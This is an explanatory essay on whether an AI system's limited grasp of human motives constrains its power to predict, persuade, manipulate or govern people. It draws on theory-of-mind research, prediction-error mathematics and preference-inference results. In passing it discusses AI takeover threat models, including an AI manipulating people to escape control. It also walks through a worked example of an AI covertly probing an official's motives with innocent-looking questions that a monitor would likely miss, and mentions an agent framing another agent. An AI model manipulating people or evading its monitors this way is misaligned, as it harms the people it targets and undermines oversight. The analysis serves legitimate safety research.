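# Whether gaps in an AI system's understanding of human motives limit its power over people

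## What it means for a machine to understand human motives

People who worry that an advanced AI system could manipulate or control humans usually assume that it would understand them. Psychologists call this understanding theory of mind, the ability to explain, predict or influence behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. They first asked whether chimpanzees have it, then spent decades studying it in children. Researchers now ask whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have it too. These models talk fluently about what people in general want, but it is much less clear whether they can work out what one particular person wants, or whether they would need to in order to influence her.

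Suppose an AI system is handling the paperwork to connect a new data centre to the power grid, and one official has to approve the connection. The system has her name, her job title and a few of her past decisions, but nothing that shows whether she cares most about her career, the rules or her colleagues. If she cares most about her career, it would help to mention that the minister has been asking about delays. If she cares most about the rules, that remark would look like pressure, and a table showing how the application meets each clause would work far better. If she cares most about her colleagues, the most persuasive point is probably that a complete file would save her team a month of work.

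A system trying to persuade someone could be ignorant about her in two ways. Her informational state is what she knows or believes about the situation, such as whether she thinks the local grid is already full. Her motivational state is what she wants or values, and how strongly. News that the grid has spare capacity will change her decision only if she believed otherwise and also cares about capacity, so knowing one state without the other is of limited use to a persuader. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a persuasion game on this distinction, in which a player has to learn what the other side knows and values before working out which facts to reveal and which to hold back.

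### Sally, Anne and the food truck

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were writing about chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly, and because attributing one lets an observer predict what someone will do. Motives fit this description well. The official's record contains only approvals and refusals, and the reader has to infer any motive behind them.

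The standard test for theory of mind is the false-belief task, which checks whether someone can tell what another person believes when that belief is wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. Most children under four say the box, because they know the marble is there. Language models now routinely pass this classic version, though researchers argue about what this proves.

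One reason for the argument is that a person can correctly predict where Sally will look without thinking about her mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) points out that it is enough to have learned that people tend to look for things where they last saw them. This would be an associative theory of mind, which consists of learned links between cues and behaviour, with no model of the mental states that cause the behaviour. A causal theory of mind is a model of how beliefs and desires together produce behaviour, so a person or machine that has one can work out how changing a belief or desire would change what someone does.

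When the task is only to predict what someone will do, understanding their motives can be hard to tell apart from knowing their habits. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, show where the two differ. In their example, Harold likes to buy lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it this morning in the north car park, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north, either by reasoning about what he believes and wants or by remembering that he always goes where he last saw the truck.

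Grace wants to get Harold to the truck. Suppose he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south car park. His use of that door then predicts very well that he will go south, but urging him to use it won't get him to the truck, because he would walk out and turn north. Telling him to look out of the south window works, because what he sees there corrects his belief. Grace can even get him there without letting their officemate Luke know about the truck, by telling both men that there are free T-shirts in the south car park when she knows that only Harold wants one. She has to work out this plan from what Harold believes, what he wants and how the two combine, because no record of his past lunches contains it.

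Planning theory of mind is the use of a causal theory of mind to find out another person's mental states and choose actions that change them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns the Sally and Anne story into a test of this ability by placing the test-taker in the scene, where it must make Sally believe something false.

Ho and colleagues also describe influence by habit, which works differently from Grace's plan. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may start using it more often without ever asking why he smiles. They think such habits plausibly account for much of everyday influence. A causal model is worth the effort mainly when the situation is new. Grace might know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty car park, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla or his grandmother there.

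Software can have a causal model too, at least in a toy setting. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, argue that a model trained on records of where people go can predict that people with a certain history will visit a certain place, but offers no principled way to predict what they would do if they came to believe the place was closed. Their alternative runs on a simulated town with 24 destinations, where each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a set of places he believes to be open. The model estimates the preferences and the beliefs separately, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far. When the researchers edited a pedestrian's beliefs so that a place counted as closed, the predicted chance of his going there fell, though in what they call a complex way. But they could train the model only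 because the simulator supplied the true beliefs and preferences as labels, which real records of human behaviour lack.

### Predicting, persuading, manipulating, governing

"Power over people" covers several activities, which don't all require the same knowledge. Predicting the official means saying in advance whether she will approve. Persuading her means changing what she believes or chooses by communicating with her. Manipulating her means influencing her by deceiving her or exploiting weaknesses in her judgement, for instance by inventing a deadline so that she has no time to check the file. Manipulation is also persuasion when it happens in conversation, but it can happen without conversation. Slater and colleagues describe an AI agent that frames another agent for something it did itself, by leaving misleading evidence within easy reach and suppressing the rest.

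To govern people is to keep many of them acting within rules or arrangements that one controls, over a long time and whether or not they agree. A tax office governs millions of people without ever having investigated their private feelings about tax. It needs to know roughly how people respond to fines, deadlines and forms, and if it is badly wrong about this, people will find ways around the rules. But this is knowledge about a population, and it could be quite good even if the office knows almost nothing about any one taxpayer.

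Persuasion shows the same contrast between a population and a person. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a message wins over 30% of its readers and puts off 25%. If a million voters read it, the sender gains a net 50,000 without needing to know who was in which group. With the official, the same message either helps or backfires, depending on the fact about her that the system lacks. An average effect is enough for influence over a large population but not over one named person, especially if a clumsy first attempt makes her suspicious of the next one.

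How much this protects the named person depends on whether anyone else could take her place. If any one of twenty officials could sign, and a generic message had an independent 10% chance of persuading each, the chance that at least one would sign is about 88%. The system could then rely again on how people tend to respond, without understanding any one official's motives. But approaching all twenty would also raise the risk that one of them reports it.

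### Four sources of a gap

A system could fail to understand the official's motives for any of four reasons: it lacks data about her, it uses the data poorly, her behaviour is consistent with more than one set of motives, or some error is irreducible. The reason matters because greater capability would remove some of these causes but not others.

Some simple mathematics helps to separate them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. Write X for what the predictor knows about a person, Y for what the person goes on to do, and f(X) for the prediction:

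E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part on the right is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. The second, which they call learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true average for those people.

Suppose a hundred officials have identical files, and 60 of them approve while 40 refuse. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the best available prediction for each official is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A system that predicts 0.8 instead adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.28. If someone then learns which fifty officials are up for promotion, and all fifty of those approve but only ten of the others do, that one extra fact lowers the best achievable error from 0.24 to 0.08 without a cleverer predictor.

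Learning error, the part of this sum that comes from poor use of the data, is the part that greater capability most directly reduces. It can be large even when the data are rich. Lundberg and colleagues studied an attempt to predict American teenagers' school grades from 12,942 facts about each child's first nine years, with 2,121 children to learn from. Even if each fact were a yes or no, the possible combinations would far outnumber all the people who have ever lived, so any algorithm has to guess how to generalize from very few cases. Better methods, more cases and better background knowledge of people all improve that guess.

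Some gaps come from missing data, like the promotion that nobody had looked up. In the same study, one girl did much better than the best algorithm predicted. When the researchers interviewed her family, they learned that an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a bad period at home. The survey included thousands of questions but had not captured the network of people around her. A more capable system could close some of these gaps by asking better questions, searching more records or inferring more from small hints. But it would still need access to the information, and intelligence can only partly substitute for that. If the official has never written down what she cares about and won't discuss it, a brilliant system may have as little information about her as a mediocre one.

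Underdetermination is the situation in which several explanations fit all possible observations equally well. The equation doesn't capture it, because a predictor can be right about what someone does and wrong about why. A milder version is common. As Doering and colleagues note, any finite stretch of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states. A man who stops going to his usual café may believe that it has closed, or he may have gone off coffee. (Preferences never change in their simulated town, which rules out the second explanation, but real people's preferences do change.) More observation often settles such cases. An official who follows the rules out of ambition, for example, will show it when the rules and her career conflict. In the strict version no observation would settle the matter, and there is a formal proof that this can hold even for a person's complete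 behaviour. However capable a system is, it can then choose between the explanations only by making assumptions about what people are like, and those assumptions might be wrong. This may not hinder a persuader much, though. If two motives would produce the same response to every possible message, someone who only wants a signature doesn't need to tell them apart.

Irreducible error is what remains for the best possible predictor using the available information, but researchers disagree about whether the term should depend on what information is available. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines it relative to a given set of facts, as do Lundberg and colleagues, so by their definition the whole 0.24 in the example is irreducible until somebody changes the task by adding the promotions. Yan and Rahal object in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) that this makes people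 sound more unpredictable than anyone has shown them to be. They would keep the word for true randomness, which no measurement or method could ever remove, and they add that nobody can know how much of the present error is of that kind. The simplest way to keep the four sources apart is to count whatever somebody could have found out in time as missing data, and only the error left after that as irreducible.

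Some unpredictability probably remains. Another girl in the grades study did badly at school, and the researchers think this may be because her father died unexpectedly after they had collected the last of the data used for prediction. Similarly, the official might argue with her manager on the morning the application arrives. However capable a system is, it can't look up an event that hasn't happened yet, but it may be able to work around the problem by predicting over shorter periods. Yan and Rahal's example is that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for three elections from now.

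### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

In many accounts of how an AI system could gain dangerous amounts of power, it does so by influencing people. Somebody has to give the system access to money or machines, carry out the physical work, or decide not to switch it off. If the system were reliably bad at finding out what people want, that weakness might hinder it at those steps without anyone having to design a safeguard. But relying on the weakness would be dangerous if it is temporary or doesn't affect how well the system can influence people.

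People who think about this question tend to take one of three views. The first is that the gap will close, because current systems misread motives through lack of data and poor use of it, and better systems with more access to people's lives will fix both. The second is that part of the gap is permanent, because behaviour never fully settles what a person's motives are and some of what people do depends on chance. The third is that influence does not require understanding, because arguments, incentives and tricks that work on most people can give a system a great deal of power even if it never learns what any individual wants.

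## The view that the gap closes as systems improve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential case for this view in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. He names six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on these skills, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. Bostrom calls such a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, which for social manipulation would include those of every advertising agency, diplomat and con artist.

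Bostrom thinks AI systems may have very uneven skills, and that a system could use one skill to build others. An AI that was good at AI research but very bad with people could improve its own software until it was good with people too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect something similar in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes them as saying that a superintelligence would exceed "every human at almost every mental task". People are part of the world, so an AI that was better at prediction and steering in general would presumably be better at predicting and steering people. But Yudkowsky and Soares limit their definition to problems where there is room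 to do much better than humans. It isn't obvious how much room there is at working out what a stranger wants from a handful of her past decisions.

According to a review in The Spectator, they also think a new superintelligence would probably need people's cooperation at first and might have to manipulate them to get it. The reviewer recalls an experiment Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which a person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours of online chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. At least two gatekeepers did, although they knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous and it had nothing of value to offer them. This is some evidence that conversation alone can be enough to get people's cooperation. But the persuader was human. The participants also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check whether he succeeded by understanding those particular gatekeepers or by using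 arguments that would have worked on many people.

### Predicting text and modelling its writer

One reason to expect AI systems to understand people is the way companies train them. A language model learns by predicting the next word in hundreds of billions of words of human writing. If it gives the correct next word a probability of p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

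Suppose the model is reading a letter from the official in charge of grid connections and has reached the words "I have therefore decided to". If it can't predict whether she will approve or refuse, it gives each a probability of 50%, and its penalty is 1 bit. Now suppose that earlier paragraphs show how much she worries about the rules, and that a model using this information can predict her decision with 90% confidence and be right 90% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, which is less than half as large. Over billions of letters, diaries and arguments, training should favour whatever internal mechanisms detect such clues to what people care about.

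Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A person asked to invent nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a system that has to predict those words has a much harder job. Predicting which mistakes a particular person will make is also harder than making mistakes. Yudkowsky writes that GPT-4 is trained "to model what you were thinking", and he credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the idea that a system learning to predict text is learning to predict whatever produced it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with a child in a classroom, who learns to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

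There is direct evidence that chatbots form some picture of the person they are talking to. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained simple classifiers to read a chatbot's estimates of its user from the numbers inside the model. Their dashboard shows the user's estimated age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation, each with a percentage confidence. The user can also change an estimate. If she sets the gender to "male", the chatbot rewrites its answer for a man. A classifier might find information that the model never uses, but the changed answer suggests that the model does use these estimates.

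But a system can learn little about motives from these four attributes. It can know that the official is 55 and has an engineering degree and still have little idea whether she worries more about her career or her colleagues. The system may also be using only an associative theory of mind, with learned links between kinds of people and the answers they tend to like. Other evidence of modelling is more impressive but harder to measure. In a comment on *Language models model us*, one user describes getting GPT-3 to name the famous authors an unknown writer most resembled, and says this convinced him more than anything else that the model was representing the writer and not just the words. Another user replied that this would be hard to test at scale.

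Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the difficulty of a task doesn't show how well a given system will do it, or by what method. He replied by endorsing a narrower reading, that predicting text still rewards improvement after a system reaches human level. This seems right, but the improvement doesn't have to come from understanding people. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that language models already predict the next word much better than humans do, and they attribute part of the difference to memory. The models were trained on far more text than anyone could read, and they can recall exact words from many pages earlier. A model with this advantage could beat the official's husband at predicting her next word with a much poorer understanding of why she wrote it.

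A further problem is that text mostly records what people say about their motives. The official will probably write that the application fails to meet clause 14 whether she loves the rules or fears for her career. If both motives lead to the same letter, training doesn't reward a model for telling them apart. Novels, diaries and private messages contain more about why people act, though novelists make up their characters' motives and people are often wrong about their own. Companies also train chatbots on which answers users prefer. This adds information that isn't in the original text, but the answers the official prefers may only show what pleases her.

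### More data than a friend has

A friend might have spent a few hundred hours with the official. A company that runs her email, phone and search engine could have years of records, and software to go through all of them. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known evidence that such records can be a better guide to a person than acquaintance. The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had publicly approved of. The researchers trained a model to predict the questionnaire scores from the Likes, and asked friends of some of the volunteers to rate those volunteers on a shorter questionnaire.

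The model's judgements had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. It needed about 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a husband or wife. This is a striking result for such thin data and a fairly simple statistical model, years before modern chatbots.

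It is less clear what the comparison shows about understanding. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a linear prediction accounts for, which is about 31% for the computer and 24% for the friends. Both therefore left most of the differences between people unexplained, although some of the remainder is noise in the questionnaire. The computer had also learned how Likes correlate with scores from thousands of completed questionnaires, while the friends had no such training. The scores measured broad traits such as conscientiousness, which a rule-loving official and an ambitious one could share despite their different motives. An official's husband may guess her score slightly less accurately than the computer does, but still know that she would never sign anything that might embarrass her old boss.

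Language models can make such judgements without special training, although not always well. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate the same kind of traits from people's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own scores, which means they accounted for about 8% of the variation. This doesn't mean that progress reversed after 2015, because those models are now old and posts are a different kind of data from Likes. A newer model would probably infer more from the same posts, up to the limit of what they reveal.

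Emotions pose the extra problem of deciding what counts as the right answer. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky and colleagues had readers, rather than the writers, label the emotions in 58,000 Reddit comments. A system that learns from such labels learns what an onlooker would think the writer felt. This is useful to a persuader, but it fails when the official hides her irritation well enough to fool an onlooker.

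The supply of personal data is growing, partly because people volunteer it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe research finding that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, fairly quickly felt comfortable sharing intimate details of their lives. They imagine a chatbot partner asking someone what he thought of a political debate and then steering the conversation against one of the candidates. They also expect personal data to become a more important source of persuasive power, which would put organizations without it at a disadvantage. An AI system would have the same disadvantage with an official who uses none of the services whose records it can access.

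### Asking, watching and experimenting

A capable agent can gather data beyond what it starts with. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a future AI that could carry out tasks lasting weeks, "asking for clarification as necessary", and could direct humans more skillfully than the most capable people can. If such a system noticed that it didn't know what the official cared about, it could treat finding out as part of the task.

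To use invented numbers, the system might start by treating it as equally likely that she cares most about her career, the rules or her colleagues. It then asks whether she would prefer a short summary or a table that goes through the application clause by clause. Suppose 90% of officials who care most about the rules would choose the table, but only 30% of the others would. If she chooses the table, the chance that she cares most about the rules rises from 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 60%. If she answers two more such questions the same way, it reaches about 93%. None of the questions mentions her motives, and each would look like ordinary politeness.

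The calculation assumes that the system already knows how each type of official tends to answer, and that the answers are independent. If her department requires the table, for example, the system learns nothing about her from that choice. She may also need days to reply to each question, and the questions could make her suspicious. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance over three questions would be about 14%. She might then stop answering, or give whatever answers she thinks will get rid of the system fastest.

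A crowd is much easier to experiment on. A system can send different messages to thousands of people and count the replies, and one suspicious reader hardly matters. According to *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, social media already provide a controlled environment for automated experiments on human behaviour. Developers also have a commercial reason to run them. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a profitable use of AI that is easy to train for. A developer can count sales or signatures and reward the system for producing more of them. But the system can't learn from any of this how the official differs from the crowd.

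A system could also make people easier to predict by changing them. Burtell and Woodside discuss the worry that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media may have an incentive to do this. If people with extreme views click more predictably, an algorithm scored on correct predictions might show users extreme material until more users hold extreme views. Researchers at Berkeley found in a simulation that some recommendation systems shifted users' preferences away from how they would otherwise have developed, but Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether the algorithms make users more predictable in practice. If they do, the gap could shrink without the system getting any better at understanding people as they were before.

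An AI's freedom to experiment depends on who is watching it. Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously review a more powerful system's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice. The system would then run a risk by writing down a plan for testing the official's weaknesses. The review probably wouldn't stop it from asking her which format she prefers, since a well-behaved assistant would ask that too.

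### Minds as systems with regularities

The most general argument starts from the fact that a human brain is a physical system. What a person does depends on the state of her brain and what happens to her, and people's brains have a lot in common because they share an evolutionary history. If behaviour has regularities, a good enough learner with enough examples can find them. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* goes further, claiming that any naturally evolved mind would have exploitable flaws because it is a "kludge" working outside the environment that shaped it. On this account, people didn't find most of these flaws earlier because nobody could record the behaviour of millions of people for hours a day.

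MIRI's *The Problem* gives reasons to think that machine learners won't stop at the human level. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. It started with no knowledge of the game and within three days played better than any human.

The board game Diplomacy shows why people are harder to understand than Go. Seven players compete for territory and have to decide whom to trust. Researchers at Meta trained a program by self-play, as with AlphaGo Zero, for a version without communication. It exceeded human performance in a two-player version, but according to Burtell and Woodside it did extremely badly among bots that had learned from human games. Self-play had taught it to beat strong opponents like itself, but not the peculiar ways humans play. A program can learn to play Go excellently from the rules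 alone, but to play Diplomacy well with people it also needs to learn things that aren't in the rules, such as that people hold grudges.

Meta's later program, Cicero, supports the view that the gap can close when human data are available. It played the full game, including private messages between players, and used predictions of what the others intended to do when writing its own messages. In 2022 it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people. But everyone in Diplomacy is trying to win, so Cicero knew each player's main motive before the game began and had to work out their plans. The official's motives are harder to work out than her plan, which is either to sign or not.

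Some people doubt that a physical system must be predictable enough for this argument to work. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that no intelligence could predict the human brain beyond a certain accuracy, so even unlimited thinking would not bring unlimited skill. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that an intelligent agent can often do without prediction. People cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where he can control it. Similarly, a system that can't predict the official's mood could send a file so complete that her mood makes no difference. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unpredictable people are safe from influence, but making it means giving up the claim that the system would come to understand her.

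### Why skill with people might lag behind

Even if all four arguments are right, the gap could take a long time to close, because general progress needn't improve every skill equally. MIRI accepts this for weaker systems, which it expects to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", but it expects stronger ones to fall well outside the human range. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without making any animal dominant in the way humans are. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more as an elephant is to a mouse.

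Understanding of motives could also lag behind because guesses about motives are hard to check. Developers can run a program that a system has written and find out within seconds whether it works, but they usually have no way to check its guess that the official refused out of fear for her career. They can reward the system for getting her signature, but it may then get better at obtaining signatures while its explanations of why people sign remain poor. Bostrom's route of using one skill to build another has the same difficulty. An AI that redesigned itself to be a better judge of motives could only tell whether the new version was better by testing it on cases in which someone had already established people's real motives.

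## The view that part of the gap is permanent

Some people doubt that anyone can fully establish a person's real motives. They argue that behaviour always fits more than one set of motives, that people are unreliable judges of their own motives, or that understanding a mind may require having a similar one. If any of these arguments is right, part of the gap would remain however capable AI systems became, even if people's behaviour contained no noise and they did not react to being predicted.

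### Many motives for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the formal version of the first argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They mainly wanted to know how an AI could learn what people want in order to serve them, not to manipulate them. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from what they do. It usually assumes that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out the goals and the mistakes at the same time.

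Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, turns what she wants into what she does, so p(R) = π, and it contains all her foresight, haste and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann favor the observer by assuming that it already knows π completely, so it can predict everything she does and has nothing more to learn from watching her.

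Even this observer can't work out R. For any reward function whatever, some planner turns it into the observed policy, if only a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. The behaviour of the official who handles grid connections is therefore formally consistent with her wanting a promotion, wanting to be sacked or wanting nothing at all. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such explanations, which they call degenerate:

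| Planner | Reward function | Why the official refuses an application |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always picks the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Refusing is exactly what she wanted |
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She has no goal and simply refuses |
| Anti-rational: always picks the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Refusing is what she least wanted |

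A fourth explanation is more troubling because it looks less like a trick. It reverses both the true planner and the true reward. The reversed planner, −p, treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). When it is given the reversed reward, the two minus signs cancel, and −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every sensible account of what the official wants, there is another in which she wants the opposite and behaves in exactly the same way.

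Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, hardly helps to rule out a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for the official's true planner and reward is a million bits long. A short extra routine can apply the planner to the reward to get her policy, and another can turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, for example by giving a score of 1 to whatever the policy does. If the two routines add 1,000 bits in total, the shortest program for the degenerate explanation is at most 1,001,000 bits long.

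Simplicity probably favours the account with a perfect planner, because the true explanation has to include things that the policy leaves out, such as which of her actions were mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a shopper would have to specify the size of this error for each product, while an account with a perfect planner would have no errors to describe. The reversed twin is only a couple of minus signs more complex than the true account.

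Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. They rule out such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, a term nobody has defined precisely. But the loophole isn't much use to an observer, who would already need to know the true explanation to design a language that favours it.

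### A lost game of chess

A man plays thirty ordinary moves in a game of chess, then puts his queen where a knight can take it, and loses. He may have wanted to win and blundered, or he may have wanted to lose without making it obvious and chosen his moves well.

Both readings fit his moves. Suppose he had three moves available when he lost the queen, leading to a win, a draw and a loss. If he wanted to win, he valued these results at 1, 0 and −1, but his planner overlooked the knight and mistook the losing move for the winning one. If he wanted to lose, he valued them at −1, 0 and 1, and his planner correctly picked the move with the highest value. Either way, he moved the queen to the same square. His thirty earlier moves could also have been either attempts to win or cover for losing on purpose. An observer might reasonably think one reading more likely, but no observer, however intelligent,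 could tell from the moves alone which is right.

Now a spectator offers to warn him whenever he is about to lose a piece. If he wants to win, he will accept, and the next warning will change his move. If he wants to lose, he will decline, or listen and lose the piece anyway. Both readings fit everything in the record, but they lead to different predictions about what he will do next. The difference matters to a persuader because an offer to help him win would appeal to him only if he wants to win.

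If he accepts and stops losing pieces, that is strong evidence against the idea that he was skilfully trying to lose. But it is no evidence against the reversed twin, who wants to lose and has a planner that reliably frustrates this wish. The twin accepts help for the same reason that he plays good moves, because his planner picks actions that help him win. He differs from an ordinary player who wants to win only in whether the spectator did him a favour, and no offer, threat or trick would ever reveal which of the two he is.

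In its strict form, the theorem limits what anyone can know about people's wants but doesn't limit prediction. This is a serious problem for an AI that is meant to help people. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever such an AI does, there is some possible reward function on which it falls short of the best achievable outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. But a system that knew the official's complete policy, and whose only goal was to get her signature, could look up which message makes her sign.

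### Predicting people in new situations

No real observer knows anyone's complete policy. A system might have to predict what the official would do under a new rule from how she has handled a few dozen applications. Ambiguity about her motives does make that prediction harder.

Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from choices in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an observer can always fit a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the official approves 60% of complete files, approving gets ln 0.6, or about −0.51, and refusing gets ln 0.4, or about −0.92. In these models an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, so these rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly.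 But this reward function implies that she cares about approving and refusing for their own sake, regardless of the consequences. If a new law made officials personally liable for mistakes, it would still predict 60% approval, while an official who cared about her career might approve almost nothing.

There is also a less obvious family of wrong answers. If r is the true reward for taking action a in situation s, then for any function h the following reward leads to the same behaviour:

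r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new situation s′, and β is a discount on the future. Under the formula, the official receives a bonus in advance for actions that tend to lead to certain situations, then loses it once she is in them. While her actions have their usual consequences, the bonuses and deductions cancel, so they don't affect her choices. When the consequences change, the bonuses no longer match the deductions. Two reward functions that both fit everything she had done may then lead to different predictions about what she will do next.

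Mistaken guesses about beliefs cause similar trouble. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI agents, but its reasoning also applies to a person whose goal the observer already knows. In one example, an agent chooses between two treatments for a disease. In ordinary conditions the first gives a good result for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the agent prefers the second. Then the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper gives two causal models that fit all the earlier data. Under one, the treatments would now work for 20% and 80% of patients, and under the other, for 80% and 40%. Someone who has watched the agent only in ordinary conditions can't tell which model it uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

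Bellot and colleagues also show that the observer can sometimes use past behaviour to rule out some of the options in a new setting. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range further. But if the observer knows only that something has changed, and not how, it can't rule out anything.

None of this prevents good predictions of familiar behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that much of the research on learning rewards ignores the ambiguity because every candidate reward gives the same answer for the purpose at hand. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses a learned reward in a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. The improvement didn't depend on identifying whether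 a driver avoided the motorway out of fear or because he liked the scenery on another road. A system could likewise learn how the official handles routine files without learning why.

### What extra assumptions can do

People solve the chess problem all the time. Almost anyone who watched that game would say the man blundered, and they would probably be right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples might be that few people try to lose at chess and that someone who groans after a move regrets it.

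Such assumptions can narrow the choice a great deal. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) claims that anyone who knows how a person behaves and how she falls short of rationality can deduce what she wants. This is slightly too strong, since different wants can lead to the same behaviour even when we know how she chooses her actions. But an observer who knew that the chess player often overlooks knights would have good reason to think he wanted to win.

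Economists work this way. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. This let the researchers infer from the serves what players believed about their chances. Another method assumes that the observer knows the value of one action, such as walking away, in every situation. If the assumption is wrong, the model may still fit past behavior perfectly but mispredict what happens after a change.

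Watching people learn may allow a weaker assumption. One reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a plain-language version of Armstrong's argument, imagined chess programs with secret preferences, such as keeping both bishops. Armstrong replied that a program that protects its bishops might want to win and overvalue them because of a programming error. The reader then suggested assuming only that people get better at obtaining what they want. For example, a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket and cry the first time, but by the fiftieth time he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If learning moves people towards what they want, he wants the cupcake. A chess player who studies his defeats and blunders less each month likewise probably wants to win. If he wanted to lose, he would be getting steadily worse at it, which is formally possible but ruled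 out by the assumption about learning.

A machine could get many of these assumptions from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people wanted and where they went wrong. A language model trained on it will probably also label the chess player's move a blunder. Trusting such judgements is an extra assumption that observing people cannot justify, but developers in effect build it in when they train a system on human writing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a machine must be worse than people at inferring motives.

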